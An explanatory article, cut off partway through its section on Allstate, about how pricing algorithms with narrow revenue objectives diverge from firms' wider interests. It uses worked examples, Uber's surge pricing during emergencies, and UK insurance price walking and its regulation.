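# Pricing Algorithms with Narrow Revenue Objectives and the Wider Interests of the Firms That Use Them

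## What a pricing algorithm is told to maximize

A pricing algorithm is a computer program that sets prices, or recommends them to the person who does. Hotels, ticket sellers, ride-hailing apps and online shops use such programs. The Competition Bureau's *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2025), a discussion paper from Canada's competition regulator, counts more than 60 companies that sell algorithmic pricing services in Canada.

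The simplest programs follow rules that a person wrote, such as raising the price once sales pass a certain number, and the rules stay the same until somebody edits them. Others use machine learning and update their estimates as new sales come in. Dynamic pricing responds to market conditions like stock levels, the season or competitors' prices, while personalized pricing responds to data about the individual buyer. A firm can feed both kinds of data into one program, so the two are hard to separate in practice.

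A learning program also needs an objective, which is the quantity that the firm sets it to maximize or minimize. Common choices are revenue, profit, fees, units sold and, for landlords and hotels, occupancy. Firms also have to obey the law, keep their customers and protect their reputation, and a program can undermine all three while it raises the chosen number, even if its code has no bugs.

Economists call the person or firm on whose behalf someone or something acts the principal, and whoever or whatever does the acting the agent. The agent might be an employee, a pricing program or a language model that handles sales. The principal–agent problem is the difficulty of getting the agent to serve the principal's aims when the principal can observe and reward only part of what the agent does. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the design of objectives for AI systems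 as a closely related problem, because in both settings rewarding what is measurable can pull the agent away from what the principal wants.

### From past sales to a price

Most learning systems run a cycle. Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, describe a simple version. The seller first moves its price slightly up and down around the current level and records how much it sells at each price. It then fits a straight line to those records to estimate how demand responds to price. Finally, it computes the price at which that line predicts the most revenue, moves part of the way there, and starts again.

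The online fashion retailer Rue La La has run a fuller version. It sells designer clothes in events that last one to four days, and most of its revenue comes from products it has never sold before. *Analytics for an Online Retailer*, by Ferreira, Lee and Simchi-Levi, describes the tool they built. They took sales records from 2011 to mid-2013 and corrected them for items that had sold out, since those sales were limited by stock. They then trained a statistical model to predict demand from features such as an item's price, its discount, and its price relative to similar items on the same page. For each group of competing products, the program searches the permitted prices for the combination with the highest predicted revenue. It runs every day, usually in under an hour, and rebuilds its demand model from recent sales.

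The pricing algorithm described by Ferreira and her co-authors maximizes revenue from the first time each product goes on sale. They call this objective "myopic", but argue that nobody at the firm can predict well which products will compete with leftover stock in a future event, so they optimized the part they could predict.

### One shop, three prices

A small example shows how much the choice of objective matters. A shop sells one product, which costs it 20 per unit. At a price of *p*, it sells 120 − 2*p* units a week, so each increase of 1 in the price reduces weekly sales by two units.

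Revenue is price times sales, or 120*p* − 2*p*². As the price rises, revenue changes at a rate of 120 − 4*p*, which reaches zero at a price of 30, where revenue peaks. Profit is (*p* − 20) × (120 − 2*p*), and the same calculation puts its peak at 40. Every price cut increases sales volume, so a program that maximized only volume would give the product away, selling 120 units and losing 2,400 a week. If the shop must not make a loss, the price that maximizes volume is 20.

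| Objective | Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most units without a loss | 20 | 80 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Most revenue | 30 | 60 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Most profit | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |

All three objectives are reasonable for a shop owner to choose, and the highest price they produce is double the lowest. None of them accounts for the law, customers' trust, or whether this week's buyers will come back next year. Adding a cost for lost goodwill or a legal limit on the price would change the result again.

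The differences come from price elasticity, which measures how strongly the quantity bought responds to a change in price. At a price of 20, a 1% increase reduces the number of units sold by about 0.5%, so revenue rises. At 30, it reduces units sold by about 1%, and revenue barely changes. At 40, it reduces them by about 2%, so revenue falls, but the shop also avoids paying for the units it no longer sells. This is why profit peaks at a higher price than revenue does.

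The shop has to estimate the numbers 120 and 2. Say it charges 28 one week and 32 the next, and sells 64 units and then 56. The fitted line has a slope of 2 and an intercept of 120, and the revenue-maximizing price is the intercept divided by twice the slope, which gives 30. But if by chance it sells two fewer units in the first week and two more in the second, for sales of 62 and 58, the fitted slope drops to 1 and the intercept to 90, and the same formula gives a price of 45. At 45 the shop would actually sell 30 units and take in 1,350, a quarter less than it would at 30.

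Errors like this are one reason Light and Wang's sellers collect many observations before each update and then move only part of the way toward the target price. If recorded sales do not fall at higher prices, their procedure sets the target to the maximum price the seller allows. Sellers usually set a minimum and a maximum, and in this case only the maximum holds the price down.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

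A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of what the principal wants. Suppose the shop's owner wants profit, and past prices ran from 20 to 28. At 20 the shop took in 1,600 and made no profit. At 24 it took in 1,728 and made a profit of 288, and at 28 it took in 1,792 and made a profit of 512. Revenue and profit rose together every time, so the owner could sensibly conclude that revenue is a good guide to profit and set the program to maximize revenue. The program settles at 30, where revenue is highest. Raising the price to 40 would add 200 to profit but reduce revenue by 200, so the program never makes that change, even though it is the one the owner would have wanted most.

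This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once someone makes it a target. It goes back to the British economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them as instruments of control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant have distinguished four mechanisms by which a measure and a goal can diverge. In the shop they diverge because the old records covered only prices at which revenue and profit happened to agree.

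More computing power doesn't help here, because a better optimizer only finds the price of 30 faster and more exactly. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that a model cannot distinguish its proxy from the task the proxy approximates, since the proxy is the model's objective. Only someone who knows that the owner wanted profit can see that the price is wrong.

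Revenue at least has some connection to profit. The harder problem is an objective that leaves out something the principal cares about. Harm caused by a system pursuing a wrong or incomplete objective is a specification failure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows mathematically when such omissions become harmful. In its model, the principal values many attributes of the world, the objective includes only some of them, and resources are limited, so raising one attribute means lowering another. If the agent's optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the agent could lower an omitted attribute a little more, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and score higher, so it would not yet have converged. The paper also shows that if the omitted attributes can fall far enough and the principal's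 good outcomes lie within a bounded range, continuing to optimize any fixed incomplete objective eventually pushes the principal's welfare below any given level.

The shop with one product doesn't fit this model well. It can change only its price, and raising the price above 30 annoys customers further without bringing in more revenue, which limits the damage. The theorem is a better guide to a firm that also controls its fees, its renewal terms, the timing of its charges and the customers it targets, because that firm has many more ways to increase measured revenue at the expense of interests that aren't measured.

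### Why firms choose narrow objectives

Firms have decent reasons to pick a narrow objective, since they can measure revenue every day but have no such measure of trust. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its advertising revenue is easy to measure, the quality of its users' engagement is harder, and the well-being of its community is extremely hard. The designers include the first two in the objective and leave out the third because it is so hard to measure, although it counts just as much in their overall utility.

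Narrow objectives are also quick to test. In a test on about 6,000 products from January to May 2014, Rue La La accepted the tool's price increases for some groups of products and kept the old prices for others. Ferreira and colleagues estimate that the increases raised revenue by 9.7%, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.3% to 17.8%. The interval is wide, and the researchers balanced the groups on a few features instead of assigning them at random, but the test still gave a fairly clear answer in five months.

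The firm's managers had a different worry, that higher prices would make the site look like a worse deal and customers would drift away. The objective did not include this risk. The researchers compared products rather than showing different prices to different customers, because customers might have reacted badly to such an experiment. Comparing products can show whether an item sold at the higher price, but not whether the buyer came back later.

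Rue La La partly addressed this worry by limiting the prices the tool could choose. The tool could not go below the old price, cut the advertised discount below a minimum, or raise a price by more than $15 or 15%, whichever was larger. This still allowed a $40 item to rise to $55. Among the cheapest items, the increases reduced the share of stock sold, and the estimated effect on revenue was slightly negative, though the interval included zero. The firm then cut the maximum increase to $5 for items under $50. Protecting its low-price reputation therefore still depended partly on people watching the results and adjusting the limits.

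Bonuses have the same effect. A manager's bonus can depend only on something the firm can count, preferably before the end of the year. In the example shop, a manager who earns a bonus for each unit sold has a reason to choose a price of 20, at which the owner makes no profit. If the manager also picks the program's objective, the program is likely to maximize the same number that determines the bonus.

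A narrow, short-term objective may also have a legal advantage. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2018), summarizing a paper by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reports that the regulator considers an algorithm less likely to end up coordinating prices with rivals if it maximizes profit on each sale without regard for future profits. This is likely because a seller profits from coordination only if it gives up a sale today to keep prices high tomorrow. The CMA added that even the most sophisticated pricing algorithm should have a set objective, which an authority could in principle audit.

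### What the objective leaves out

The objective still leaves out the law, even when its horizon is short. The CMA's *Pricing algorithms and competition law* (2024) warns that rival firms can use pricing algorithms to carry out or monitor a price-fixing agreement. Light and Wang show that prices can also drift above the competitive level when sellers never communicate. This can happen when several sellers test higher prices at the same moments and cannot see one another's prices. Each loses fewer customers than it would have lost by raising its price alone, takes this as a sign that its customers hardly mind, and charges more. (Under other patterns of who can see whose prices, the same bias can push prices below the competitive level.) The sellers get no warning of any of this from their revenue figures. When the Competition Bureau (2026) published the responses to its consultation, its acting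 commissioner, Jeanne Pratt, named gains in efficiency and choice, but also risks to fairness, transparency and competition, none of which are included in an objective that consists of revenue.

Which omitted interest does the damage depends on the business:

- For a ride-hailing company, the fare formula leaves out public goodwill during an emergency, when a high fare looks like profiteering.
- Insurers that charge more at each renewal put at risk the trust of the customers who have stayed with them longest.
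- Fair dealing with account holders, which courts can enforce, does not appear in a bank's tally of overdraft fees.
- A company that buys houses to meet a volume target can lose sight of what those houses will resell for.
- Landlords who hand their rents to shared software may gain revenue from it and still find themselves in breach of competition law.

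## Surge pricing during emergencies

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber connect riders with independent drivers through an app. Drivers choose their own hours, so the company can't order more of them onto the road when demand rises. Instead, it can raise fares, which encourages more drivers to work and some riders to wait. This practice, called surge pricing, usually causes little trouble. But during sieges, bombings and rail failures, it has repeatedly made Uber look like a profiteer, and each time the company has eventually limited the surge and refunded money.

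### How the surge multiplier works

Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, in *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, describe the main parts of Uber's rule. Bolt, a rival, applies its own version district by district, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Uklon and Bolt see rising taxi demand in Kyiv* (2026). In outline, the process runs like this:

1. The program divides the city into zones and prices each zone separately.
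2. Within a zone, it compares the number of people who want rides with the number of drivers free to take them.
3. If riders outnumber drivers, it sets a surge multiplier above 1. The app calculates the normal fare from time and distance, then multiplies it by this factor.
4. The rider sees the higher price and must accept it before the app sends the request to nearby drivers. Some people accept, while others wait or take the train.
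5. Drivers see on a map where fares are high, and some of them head there.
6. Once riders and free cars are back in balance, the multiplier falls.

A made-up example shows what surge pricing does in two situations. Suppose a concert has just ended, and at a fare multiplier of *m* the zone has 100 − 20*m* ride requests and 20 + 20*m* drivers, each of whom can make one trip. At the normal fare (*m* = 1), 80 people compete for 40 cars. At a multiplier of 2, there are 60 requests and 60 cars, so the program stops raising the price.

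Now suppose that police are evacuating the same zone. People have fewer other ways to leave, so a high price deters them less, and drivers are warier of coming. Say there are 100 − 10*m* requests and 20 + 10*m* drivers at a multiplier of *m*. Requests and drivers are again equal at 60, but only when the multiplier is 4. As many people get a ride as after the concert, and each pays twice as much.

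The program sets fares from counts of riders and cars, with no input for why people want to leave. An evacuation changes those counts in the same direction as a concert, often by more. The program therefore tends to charge most when people are least able to refuse.

Uber presents the surge multiplier as a way to balance riders and cars, which is a less crude objective than maximizing revenue. However, the company takes a share of every fare, so it earns more per trip when fares rise. Neither objective includes public goodwill.

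### Sydney, December 2014

On 15 December 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in Sydney's central business district. As people rushed to leave the area, Uber's fares there rose to about four times their earlier level, CNN reported. GeekWire repeated reports that some customers saw a minimum fare of A$100.

Uber first defended the price. Its Sydney account posted that the company was concerned about events in the district and that fares had gone up to bring more drivers there. People on Twitter were furious. Uber had backed down within an hour of the post, according to The Conversation's *How does Uber's surge pricing work*. It made trips out of the district free for riders and offered refunds, which CNN put at up to A$200.

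On 23 December Uber published *An Apology* (Curran, 2014), a letter from its Sydney team. The letter explained that surge pricing is algorithmic and starts automatically, and called the failure to stop it at once "the wrong decision." It said Uber had fully refunded every surge fare from earlier on the day of the siege and was working on a global policy for emergencies. Christensen, in *Uber apologises over Sydney Siege price surge*, pointed out that the letter did not mention Uber's own posts promoting the higher rates.

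The program raised the fares without any information about the siege, but the staff who defended the fares knew about it. They argued that higher fares bring more drivers, which was the logic built into the program, and they considered anything else only after a public backlash. Staff who can override a program are a weak safeguard if they have the same narrow objective.

Uber's eventual fix was to keep the higher rates for drivers while charging riders nothing, according to The New Republic's *Uber's Prices Surged in Sydney During the Hostage Crisis* (2014). A surge multiplier normally both discourages riders and attracts drivers, and this fix kept only the second effect. It costs the company money, because on a trip that normally costs A$20, a driver paid at four times the usual rate would receive A$64 after a 20% commission, all of it from Uber. Free rides also remove riders' financial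 reason to hold back, so in the evacuation example, 100 people would now be asking for 60 cars.

### The New York cap

Uber already had a policy for emergencies, but it covered only the United States. Fares had doubled during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and the company had been accused of price gouging. On 8 July 2014 it signed an agreement with New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman. The agreement took effect immediately and ran for three years, according to Fox Business' *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing*.

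The agreement is based on a law New York passed in the late 1970s, when heating oil prices were climbing. Virtanen explained in *NY reaches price limit deal with car service Uber* that the law bans "unconscionably excessive prices" for essential goods and services during an abnormal disruption of the market. The disruption can come from weather, a power failure, a strike, war or another cause, but it must lead the governor to declare a state of emergency. Other states have set numerical limits on price increases, such as California's 10%. New York's phrase is too vague to put into code, so the agreement supplied a formula.

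Uber's *Partnership with American Red Cross to Support Cities and Citizens During Disasters* describes the emergency price cap that the company adopted for all its US cities. Uber looks at a city's prices over the preceding two months, excludes the three non-emergency days with the highest prices, and caps emergency fares at the highest remaining price. If multipliers peaked at 4.5, 4, 3.8 and 3.5 on the four most expensive days, the cap is 3.5. Uber also promised to donate its 20% commission on surge trips during emergencies to the Red Cross, which removes its own gain from the higher fares.

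A cap like this is a hard constraint, meaning that the program may not exceed it however much it would gain. Applying it in Sydney would probably have done little to prevent the episode there. In a New York City snow emergency in January 2016, Uber capped its cheaper UberX service at 3.5 times the normal fare, Digital Trends reported, close to the fourfold fares that caused the outrage in Sydney. The formula measures an emergency fare against the company's own recent surges, whereas most people compare it with what they usually pay. A company that surges steeply on ordinary weekends therefore gets a looser limit for emergencies.

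Using an emergency declaration as the trigger is also a problem. Governors can declare an emergency before a snowstorm arrives, as several did in January 2015, but nobody can declare one before a hostage-taking, and a surge can begin within minutes of the attack.

### Bombings, shootings and broken railways

A bomb went off in New York's Chelsea neighborhood at about 9:30 on a Saturday evening in September 2016. Roberts (2016) reported in *Uber Slammed for Surge Prices After New York City Bombing* that Uber's fares nearly doubled as people tried to leave. The company said it removed the increase in Chelsea almost immediately after learning of the explosion, and it later worked to refund customers. Uber had learned something from Sydney, and it announced the suspension well before the complaints that Roberts found, but it was still criticized in the press. The fares were also far below the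 3.5 times the normal rate that Uber's cap had allowed in January, so the New York agreement would have done little to help those riders even if it had applied.

Turning off surge pricing by hand can take a long time in an emergency. After the attack on London Bridge in June 2017, Uber's algorithm priced rides away from the area as it would on any other busy Saturday night until staff turned surge pricing off. The first emergency calls came at 10:08 p.m. Uber suspended surge pricing near the attack 42 minutes later, at 10:50, and across central London at 11:40, according to Edelstein's *Uber Criticized for Surge Pricing During London Terror Attack*.

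By 2022 Uber had a security center that watched for emergencies around the clock and a policy of capping prices immediately when one occurred. When a gunman opened fire in a Brooklyn subway station that April, fares still rose before staff turned off surge pricing in the area and capped prices across the city, as Bloomberg's *Uber Disables Surge Pricing Near Brooklyn Subway Shooting* (2022) reported.

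The largest price increase followed a more ordinary event, a train outage in Sydney in March 2023. One passenger posted that a $20 trip now cost $216. The New Daily (2023) reported that the surge started automatically and lasted about an hour. Uber said nobody had told it about the outage, although the state transport agency had warned it of earlier ones. The company promised refunds.

The state government then included Uber in its official response to transport incidents, with a direct line between the company's security center and the state's. NSW Government's *The Minns Labor Government and Uber reach Australian first agreement* describes the arrangement, which limits surge pricing during disruptions but leaves some in place to attract drivers. The arrangement addresses the right problem, since Uber's program can't respond to an outage that nobody has entered into the system. When a rail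 dispute and storms cancelled trains in January 2025, Uber confirmed to Countryman that the limit was on. Fares still doubled, but that was a much smaller increase than charging $216 for a $20 trip.

In all of these cases, a rule that suited ordinary evenings was used in conditions far outside them, a problem known as an extremal failure in discussions of Goodhart's law.

### The economic case for surging

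Economists have a good argument for surge pricing and some data to support it. Hall, Kendrick and Nosko compared a night when Uber's surge pricing worked with one when it broke. Hall and Kendrick worked at Uber. Nosko, an economist at the University of Chicago, used Uber's internal data but took no payment from the company.

On 21 March 2015, a sold-out Ariana Grande concert ended at Madison Square Garden in New York. The number of people opening the Uber app nearby rose to four times normal. The surge multiplier moved between 1 and 1.8 for 75 minutes, and the number of drivers in the area rose to as much as twice its earlier level. The share of requests that ended in a completed trip stayed steady, and riders waited 2.6 minutes on average.

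On the night of New Year's Eve, at 1:24 a.m., a technical fault switched off surge pricing across New York City for 26 minutes, and fares dropped from 2.7 times the standard rate to the standard rate. Waiting times jumped and the completion rate fell steeply. Hall and colleagues say in their abstract that waits reached eight minutes and that 25% of requests went unfulfilled, but the body of their paper says that most riders got no ride. These descriptions don't fit together well, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction is clear.

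The outage is the stronger evidence, because the fault happened at random while demand was high. But it wiped out the data on drivers, so nobody can tell whether drivers went home when the fare dropped or the same drivers faced many more requests. Driver data exists for the concert, but as the researchers acknowledge, drivers may have known when the show would end and come anyway.

A different fault temporarily hid the map of surging fares from some of Uber's drivers in 10 large cities, and researchers compared them with drivers who could still see it. According to *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners*, seeing the map explained between 10% and 60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves. So drivers do move toward higher fares, but the study covers ordinary working conditions and doesn't show how many would move toward a bombing.

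A fare that is too low can also leave everybody worse off. When demand uses up all the nearby cars, the app sends drivers to riders who are far away. Drivers then spend more time on unpaid trips to pick people up, earn less and quit for the night, which leaves even fewer cars. Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2018), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, argue that raising prices stops this spiral, and that a company banned from surge pricing would probably charge high prices all the time.

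Castillo (2025), in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, used a model built from Uber's data to compare surge pricing with a uniform price level that Uber would choose. Surge pricing raised total welfare by 2.15% of gross revenue. By the same measure, riders gained 3.57%, drivers lost 0.98%, and Uber's current profits fell by 0.50%. Riders at every income level gained. The largest losses were among drivers who work long hours, especially women.

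These figures are evidence against the popular idea that surge pricing exploits riders. But they cover the whole market, and a siege is a tiny part of it, so surge pricing could benefit riders over a year and still be a bad rule for a few hours of crisis. On the day of the siege, The New Republic accepted the economic argument and conceded that the rich would get home more easily than the poor. It still doubted that the extra profit could outweigh the damage to Uber's reputation, though it did not estimate that damage.

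### What a cap does to the number of cars

The disagreement over caps is about how drivers respond to higher prices. In the evacuation example, a multiplier of 4 brought 60 cars. With a cap of 2, only 40 cars would come and 80 people would want them, so 20 more people would have to stay than without the cap. But if danger kept all but 30 drivers away at any price, 30 people would leave whether the multiplier rose to 7 or was capped at 2. The cap would then change only who left and how much they paid.

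Much also depends on how tight the cap is. Here is what several limits would allow on a trip that normally costs 20:

| Limit | Highest fare |
|---|---|
| UberX in New York's snow emergency, January 2016 (3.5 times normal) | 70 |
| Lyft in the northeastern storm, January 2015 (twice normal) | 40 |
| Agreement in Kyiv, October 2026 (75% above the base fare) | 35 |
| California's 10%, if measured from the normal fare | 22 |

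Fortune (2015) reported a cap at Lyft, a US competitor of Uber. The Kyiv agreement is a recent test under much worse conditions, as Russian attacks have repeatedly closed bridges and stopped the metro. On 22 October 2026, a trip from the Osokorky district to the central square could cost about 1,325 hryvnias, compared with the usual 190 to 240, according to RegioNews' *Меморандум не допоміг* ("The memorandum didn't help"). Five days later, Bolt, Uklon, Uber and OPTI signed the agreement with the government. UNN's *In Kyiv, the increase in taxi prices during alerts will be limited* (2026) reported that the limit applies during air raid alerts and transport shutdowns, and for at least two hours after the all-clear or until normal service returns.

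Uklon, a Ukrainian ride-hailing company, had warned that if fares were capped during alerts, drivers would refuse orders and the market would practically stop, according to Finance.ua's *Тарифи на таксі під час тривог можуть обмежити* ("Taxi fares during alerts may be capped").

Two days after the signing, the Osokorky trip still cost 753 to 799 hryvnias in the early morning, the local site Типовий Київ reported. With a 75% limit on increases, the usual fare could have risen to 420 at most. The site added that nobody could work out what base fare the companies were using. A percentage limit needs an agreed starting price, and a fare that changes all day doesn't have an obvious one.

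In early November, Uklon and Bolt said they couldn't fill some requests during long air alerts, Interfax-Ukraine reported in *Taxi demand in Kyiv during prolonged air alerts exceeds available driver numbers*. The companies had described the same shortage in September, before fares were capped. Bolt said then that demand rose by 30% to 50% on average during long alerts, while the number of active drivers shrank the longer an alert lasted. Uklon added that completed rides could fall somewhat at the peak of an alert, even though its fares were free to rise. Drivers were staying away because of the danger, heavy traffic and jammed GPS signals. To bring some of them back, Bolt let drivers correct their location by hand, which it says reduced waiting times and the number of unfilled requests.

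## Higher renewal prices for loyal customers

Car and home insurers can set a separate price for each customer, whereas a surge multiplier raises the fare for everyone in a zone. Insurers can do this because policies usually last a year and each customer gets their own quote at renewal. Some insurers have raised a customer's price at each renewal, a practice called price walking, because long-standing customers rarely leave. The extra amount that loyal customers pay is called a loyalty penalty.

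### How a program picks a renewal price

The insurer first estimates what a customer will cost over the next year, mainly in claims. A second model, trained on past renewals, estimates how likely that customer is to stay at each possible price. If *c* is the expected cost, *p* the price and *r*(*p*) the chance of renewal at that price, the expected margin is

*r*(*p*) × (*p* − *c*)

The program picks the price at which this is highest.

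Ann and Ben are two invented customers who each cost £300 a year to insure. Ann looks at comparison websites, and her chance of renewing falls by 10 percentage points for every £10 the insurer charges above £300. Ben lets his policy renew automatically, and his chance falls by only 4 points for every £10.

| Renewal price | Ann stays | Expected margin on Ann | Ben stays | Expected margin on Ben |
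|---|---|---|---|---|
| £320 | 80% | £16.00 | 92% | £18.40 |
| £350 | 50% | £25.00 | 80% | £40.00 |
| £400 | 0% | £0 | 60% | £60.00 |
| £425 | 0% | £0 | 50% | £62.50 |
| £450 | 0% | £0 | 40% | £60.00 |

The program charges Ann £350 and Ben £425. The best markup over cost equals the chance of renewal divided by how much that chance falls with each extra pound, which is 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = £50 for Ann and 0.5 ÷ 0.004 = £125 for Ben. Their risk is identical, so the whole £75 difference comes from Ben's reluctance to leave.

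At these prices each of them leaves half the time, which seems bad for the insurer. This happens because the formula counts only one year's profit. Suppose the insurer adds £50 to the objective for each customer who stays, to represent profit in later years. The formula becomes *r*(*p*) × (*p* − *c* + 50), and the best prices fall to £325 for Ann and £400 for Ben, but the gap is still £75. An insurer can therefore put a value on keeping customers and still charge the most loyal ones more.

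The price walks up over several years because the insurer limits each annual increase. A single jump to £425 might prompt even Ben to shop around. If he joined at an introductory price of £280 and the insurer caps increases at 15% a year, his renewal prices would be £322, £370 and then £425.

### The UK study and the 2022 rule

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers in the UK, found in 2018 that home insurers earned different margins on customers who posed the same risk and cost the same to serve (*Analysis informing the proposed pricing remedy*, 2020). In its October 2019 interim report on home and motor insurance, *General insurance pricing practices*, the FCA concluded that insurers often sold new customers policies at a discount and aimed later increases at those less likely to switch. Six million policyholders paid high prices in 2018 and would have saved £1.2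 billion, about £200 each, if they had paid the average for their risk.

The FCA's *Technical Annex* (2025) to its later evaluation gives an example from the study. For a typical level of risk, new motor customers paid £285 on average, while those who had been with their insurer for more than five years paid £370.

Some insurers also made leaving harder, for instance by letting people buy online but requiring a phone call to stop automatic renewal. Many customers did not know about these practices. A third of customers who paid high prices showed at least one sign of vulnerability, according to *GI pricing practices market study*, the consultancy Oxera's commentary on the interim report.

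Since 1 January 2022, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has barred firms from charging customers more to renew home or motor insurance than they would pay as new customers. This is a hard constraint on a pricing program. The FCA also applied the rule to add-ons, required firms to let customers cancel automatic renewal through any channel they could have bought through, and made a senior manager confirm compliance every year. It forecast that consumers would save £4.2 billion over ten years. Its first published figure was £3.7 billion, which it corrected after finding an error in its code, according to the page for its *General insurance pricing practices market study*.

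Suppose the insurer must charge Ann and Ben the same amount. The price with the highest combined margin is about £371, which is £54 less than Ben was paying and £21 more than Ann was. A rule like this can lower the average price, but it raises the price for people who shop around. Ben now pays the same price that Ann and others like her compare with rival offers, so competition for new customers starts to protect him too.

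### What the 2025 evaluation found

*An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) checked the forecast against records from 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers. These firms held about 80% of the home market and 57% of the motor market by premiums. Each supplied policies for roughly a tenth of its customers from the start of 2019 to March 2024, so the data include up to three renewals under the new rule. The evaluators work in the regulator's own economics department, but an outside academic reviewed their work.

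| Average price paid | 2019–2021 | 2022 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 |

In home insurance, the price gap between existing and new customers fell from £95.38 to £49.17. Almost all of the narrowing came from new customers paying about £46 more, while existing customers paid only 49p less. The 49p fall understates the benefit to existing customers, because prices generally and insurers' expected claims were both rising fast.

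In motor insurance, by contrast, the difference between new and existing customers' prices grew. New customers had been paying £20.76 more, and this rose to £109.19. The evaluators count this as a success. Long-standing motor customers tend to have more driving experience and cost less to insure, yet before 2022 they paid nearly as much as new customers. The margin an insurer expects to earn at each length of stay is a better test than the price difference. Before the rule, that margin rose steeply the longer customers had stayed. Afterwards it still rose somewhat, but much less steeply.

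Some of the remaining rise in price with tenure is legal. People who choose a more expensive policy for reasons other than price are also more likely to renew it, so they make up a larger share of long-standing customers even when firms have not raised their prices for staying. When the regulator investigated suspicious patterns at individual firms, it mostly found technical errors or explanations of this kind.

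Comparing average prices before and after 2022 cannot show the rule's effect, because the pandemic had cut motor claims and inflation then raised repair costs. Every insurer also came under the rule on the same day, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, so the evaluators compared policies with different amounts of earlier price walking. They grouped policies with the same underwriter, intermediary, sales channel and type of cover, and measured how much the margin in each group had risen with each extra year of tenure before the rule. They then tested whether prices fell more after January 2022 in the groups with the most price walking. Prices in heavily and lightly affected groups had moved in parallel until then, which supports the comparison.

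By this method, the rule lowered motor prices by an estimated £6.63 a policy, a little over 1% of the average price, with a plausible range of £0.68 to £12.59. Across 27.9 million policies, the central estimate is about £185 million a year, or £1.6 billion over ten years, compared with the £2.5 billion that the regulator had forecast for motor. The estimated effect on home insurance prices was not statistically significant. The rule may have had no effect there, or the method may have been too weak to detect one. Because the method compares insurers that did a lot of price walking with those that did little, it would also miss any change that affected both groups equally, such as stronger competition across the whole market.

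Compliance mostly cost firms more than the regulator had forecast. Small firms reported average one-off costs of £5.0 million, against a forecast of £2.2 million, and annual costs of £0.8 million, against £0.3 million. Large firms reported annual costs of £1.2 million, against a forecast of £0.7 million, but their one-off costs were £6.3 million, below the forecast of £9.4 million. Firms answered these questions voluntarily, and those with the highest costs had the most reason to reply.

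The evaluators also describe two ways around the rule. In brand cycling, an insurer prices one brand cheaply until it has enough customers, then raises the price for everyone on it and starts recruiting through another brand. In tiered pricing, it launches a cheaper "bronze" version for new customers and renames the existing policy "silver" or "gold" without changing its price. Both practices comply with the wording of the rule, since a new buyer of the old brand or the renamed policy would pay the same high price as an existing customer. The number of basic "essentials" car policies on one comparison website almost tripled after January 2022. Insurers may be avoiding the rule, or households may just be short of money, and the regulator says it has to judge each case separately.

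### Do loyal customers pay for cheap introductory offers?

Insurers have a serious defense of price walking, that the money goes back to customers. Suppose half of all new customers resemble Ann and half resemble Ben. An insurer can expect to earn £25 on Ann's first renewal and £62.50 on Ben's, or about £44 on average. Competing insurers will give up roughly that much to win a customer, so they charge about £256 in the first year for cover that costs £300 to provide, and none of them makes unusual profits. This fits Oxera's observation that insurers were profitable but that there was no evidence of excessive profits.

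The evaluation partly supports this. New customers lost their cheap deals after 2022, and the average price of home insurance did not measurably change, as one would expect if renewal profits had been paying for the discounts. Motor insurance prices fell slightly. Price walking therefore probably moved money between customers more than from customers to insurers.

But the refund doesn't go to the people who paid. Ann can switch every year and buy below cost each time, while Ben gets the discount once and pays the higher price for as long as he stays. Whether this is unjust depends partly on who switches and who stays, which the evaluators couldn't tell because they had data on policies, not people. Those who stay may be vulnerable people who struggle to shop around, or wealthy people who don't bother to. Some of those who lost their cheap deals may be poor people who had worked hard to find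 them.

The FCA estimated that insurers also spent £2.3 billion a year on attracting new business. According to its final report of September 2020, firms wrote almost 46 million home and motor policies in 2019, so this comes to about £50 per policy. Some of this spending would exist under any pricing rule, but all customers bear the cost of luring people back and forth between insurers, and they get no extra cover for it.

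Another reply is that Ben could call his insurer and negotiate. Mondaq's *ASIC Puts Motor Vehicle Premium Transparency Under The Spotlight* summarizes a 2026 review of car insurance by Australia's financial regulator, which found that more than 30% of customers who contacted their insurer negotiated a lower premium without reducing their cover. But participants in the review's survey generally believed that calling would change nothing, so these discounts do little for the customers least inclined to ask.

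Consumers in the UK study disliked price walking whether they switched or stayed, and one who regularly shopped around said "it makes me feel cheated." The defense shows that an insurer can break even on the practice over a customer's lifetime, but it does not account for what happens when loyal customers find out.

### Allstate's plan for Maryland

The UK banned price walking after it was already in use, but Maryland regulators stopped a similar plan before it took effect. In 2014, Allstate, a large US insurer, asked them to approve new car insurance rates. It said its updated risk analysis showed that nearly all of its 93,000 customers in the state were paying outdated premiums, according to HackerNoon's copy of a later investigation. Allstate proposed to move them toward the new rates with what it called a retention model. The stated goal was to limit cancellations caused by sticker shock,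 according to The Markup's *Suckers List* (2020). When regulators asked questions, Allstate gave them thousands of pages, including the effect on each customer.

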